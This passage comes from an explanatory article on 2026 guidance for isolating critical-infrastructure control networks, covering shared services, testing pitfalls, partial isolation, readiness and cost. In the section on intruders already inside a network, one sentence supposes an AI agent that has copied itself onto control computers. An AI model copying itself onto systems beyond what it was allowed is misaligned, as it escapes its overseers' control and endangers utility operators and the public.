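The agencies also advise operators to make sure that nobody can control backup batteries or generators from a less critical network, since an intruder might switch them off, as the attackers in Ukraine did.

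Separate equipment becomes expensive over long distances. A company with its own fibre-optic cable can reserve one pair of fibres for vital systems, although a digger that cuts the cable will disconnect both those systems and the office network. Many companies rent lines from a telecommunications carrier whose equipment also serves thousands of other customers. The agencies tell operators to treat these lines as hostile and to encrypt everything they send over them, using a dedicated device at each end.

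Encryption stops an intruder in the carrier's network from reading commands or altering them unnoticed, but it cannot keep the line working. On 8 July 2026 a failure at Telstra, an Australian carrier, interrupted telephone calls, card payments and regional trains in Victoria, according to iTnews. A power company that relied on the same carrier to reach its substations would need another route, such as its own radio link, or enough staff to visit them.

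A *data diode*, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, can make a long disconnection less disruptive. It could send meter readings to the billing department while letting nothing back into the OT. But many programs wait for a reply before they send more data, so a badly chosen diode can stop the transfer.

### Services that the two networks share

A cut can also fail because the OT relies on a service in the office network that nobody thought of as part of the control system. The joint guide lists several such services.

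| Shared service | What it does for OT | What can go wrong after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | Checks staff passwords | Staff cannot log in to control computers |
| Name and address services | Help machines find each other | Programs cannot find their servers, and restarted machines may get no address |
| Time service | Keeps clocks in step | Some logins fail, and records from different sites no longer match |
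| Certificate service | Lets machines prove their identity | Certificates expire and machines refuse to connect |
| Shared storage | Holds programs and data | Control programs lose their files |
| Shared computers | Run office and control programs on the same hardware | Staff cannot remove one group without stopping the other |
| Backup and document systems | Hold settings and device software | Technicians cannot rebuild a broken controller |

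Computers shared in this way usually run *virtual machines*, programs that each behave like a separate computer. A network diagram may show two virtual machines on different networks even though both run on the same physical computer.

Some of these problems appear only after weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that a control computer's clock drifts four seconds a day from the login server's. After 90 days the clocks are six minutes apart, and a common login system rejects machines whose clocks differ by more than five minutes. A 90-day certificate renewed the day before a three-month cut will also expire before the cut ends.

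Recovery also depends on other systems. *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, highlights licensing servers, which confirm that a customer has paid for a program. A technician might reinstall the control software from a perfect backup and find that it will not start without permission from the manufacturer's server.

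Isolated operators need people and supplies as much as they need servers. If every water company in a region isolates its plants in the same week, they will all want the same few engineers, fuel suppliers and chemical deliveries. The agencies advise operators to check that their contracts give them priority. That helps an individual company, but a supplier with three engineers cannot give 20 customers priority at the same time.

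### Why one test can miss a dependency

Suppose a company has two control centres, North and South, which both check passwords with a server at head office. Staff test North by cutting its link to head office. North's computers reach the server through South instead, so everything still works. South passes its test for the same reason. In an emergency the company cuts both links, and nobody in either centre can log in because neither centre can reach the server.

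The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one or a few may not reveal every dependency. Even a test of every system can miss problems if it lasts only an afternoon, since clocks will barely drift and certificates may not expire in that time. An operator could simulate some of these later problems by setting clocks wrong in a test laboratory.

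Operators have an understandable reason to put off a full test, because a failed one could cut off customers. They can reduce this risk by testing when demand is low and having crews ready at the most important sites. A fault during a test is also much easier to repair than the same fault during an attack, when the supplier may be unreachable. American agencies had already given similar advice in CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, which recommends practising manual operation and regularly testing backup systems.

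The operator also has to keep checking that the OT is still isolated after a real cut. Over three months, somebody may plug in a laptop or restore an old link to save time. The joint guide recommends automatically trying to send data between the office network and the OT, with an alarm if any gets through.

### Operators that cannot fully isolate

The agencies accept that complete physical isolation of every site may be impractical for organisations whose sites are scattered or whose main service depends on the internet. In the web version, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives different advice to three groups. It recommends full physical separation and isolation for industrial infrastructure, such as a treatment plant. It advises operators of distributed infrastructure to use dedicated lines where possible and encryption elsewhere, and online services to strengthen the boundary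 around their OT and keep the systems that administer the network separate from everything else.

Many utilities belong to more than one of these groups. A water company may be able to isolate its treatment plant but depend on a mobile network to control pumps across the city. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) advised members that complete isolation at every site is not feasible for many utilities, and drew their attention to shared services and carrier lines instead. The agencies also urge operators that must stay connected to make sure they can rebuild their systems quickly.

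Isolation also creates security risks. A computer that normally receives monthly security updates will miss about three in three months, and if staff reconnect it before updating it, it will be exposed to attacks that other companies have already blocked. Outside specialists who usually watch the network for intruders can no longer do so. Staff have to carry files in on USB drives, which may be infected, and the machine that scans the drives may not be getting updates either.

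Disconnecting a network also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that isolation "on its own is not enough" without controls within the network. His company has a commercial interest in this argument, but CISA's assumption that attackers already have some access supports it. Disconnection would also not remove an AI agent that had copied itself onto the control computers.

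### How many operators could do it in 2026?

No known published survey or exercise shows how many operators could run in isolation for three months. The evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that many could not.

ASD conceded in its 2025 guidance that operators might struggle at first, depending on their networks, business processes and staffing. Plumb (2026) wrote in *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* that most operators see the need for isolation but many do not know how to do it well. Winebrenner of the security company Elisity said in an article that longform.social reposted that operators cannot plan to work without third parties until they can list them, and that most operators cannot yet do so. Neither article gives a figure to support its claim, and Elisity stands to gain if operators worry about this problem.

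HSToday described a survey of people responsible for OT in the US federal government. Those whose organisations had experienced incidents were more likely to report staff shortages, gaps in network segmentation and upgrades delayed by tight budgets. These problems could plausibly make isolation harder, but the survey did not measure whether organisations could isolate their systems, and it did not cover private utilities.

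Real attacks provide somewhat better evidence about short disconnections. Crews in Braham and Ukraine ran their systems by hand for a while, though the Ukrainians were improvising. Neither case shows whether a utility could keep operating for three months with tired staff, expired certificates and no help from suppliers.

CISA has begun to collect more direct evidence. In May, Andersen said the agency had started the first couple of assessments in a pilot programme that checks, among other things, whether operators can work in isolation. Regional offices would carry out much of this work, but layoffs, retirements and forced moves had badly weakened them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The administration had approved 329 new employees for the agency, and Andersen said the regional teams were a high priority. WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) reported that CISA also asked utilities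 for their opinions of the initiative, but these would not show whether a plant can run while disconnected.

### Cost, staff and the lack of a requirement

Operators may never see a return on the money they spend on separate switches, dedicated lines and spare controllers. Hutchison acknowledged to iTnews that companies would have to invest in planning and perhaps in changing their systems. ASD published the guidance partly so that companies could include this work in the multi-year budgets they were already preparing. The joint guide also presents separation as a gradual process in which every step makes an attack harder, so a small company can start by removing an unused remote connection.

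CISA argues that the same preparations help during storms and ordinary equipment failures, which are much more common than attacks by foreign governments. That is a good argument for printed plans, spare parts and practice in manual operation, but a weaker one for a second set of switches whose main purpose is to keep intruders out.

The agencies offer less help with staffing. They advise operators to plan for manual work and prioritize critical services, which frees some employees, but a two-person department has nobody to reassign. Some older equipment may help. Patrick Gillespie of the security company GuidePoint told DataBreachToday that OT is much older than the internet, so some systems can still run without it.

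Regulators could make the advice compulsory, but there is little sign yet that they have. ASD has no enforcement powers, and Hutchison said Australia's Department of Home Affairs would decide whether to require any of it. New Zealand was still deciding which services count as critical infrastructure when it issued the joint guide, according to NCSC-NZ's *Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026). In the United States, Crowell & Moring expect that regulators, insurers and courts may still judge an operator against the guidance after an incident. The firm sells advice on preparing for this, but a company that ignored a federal warning would plainly have trouble defending that choice in court.

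A voluntary plan may leave even a well-run company underprepared, because customers would bear most of the loss. Suppose preparation costs $5 million a year and each year there is a 1% chance of a crisis that requires long isolation (these figures are also invented). Without preparation, the crisis would cost the company $50 million and its customers $950 million. Preparation that prevented all of these losses would save the company an average of $500,000 a year, far less than it costs, but would save the company and its customers a combined average of $10 million a year. To get the company to prepare, a government would probably have to require it, help pay for it or let the company recover the cost through its prices.
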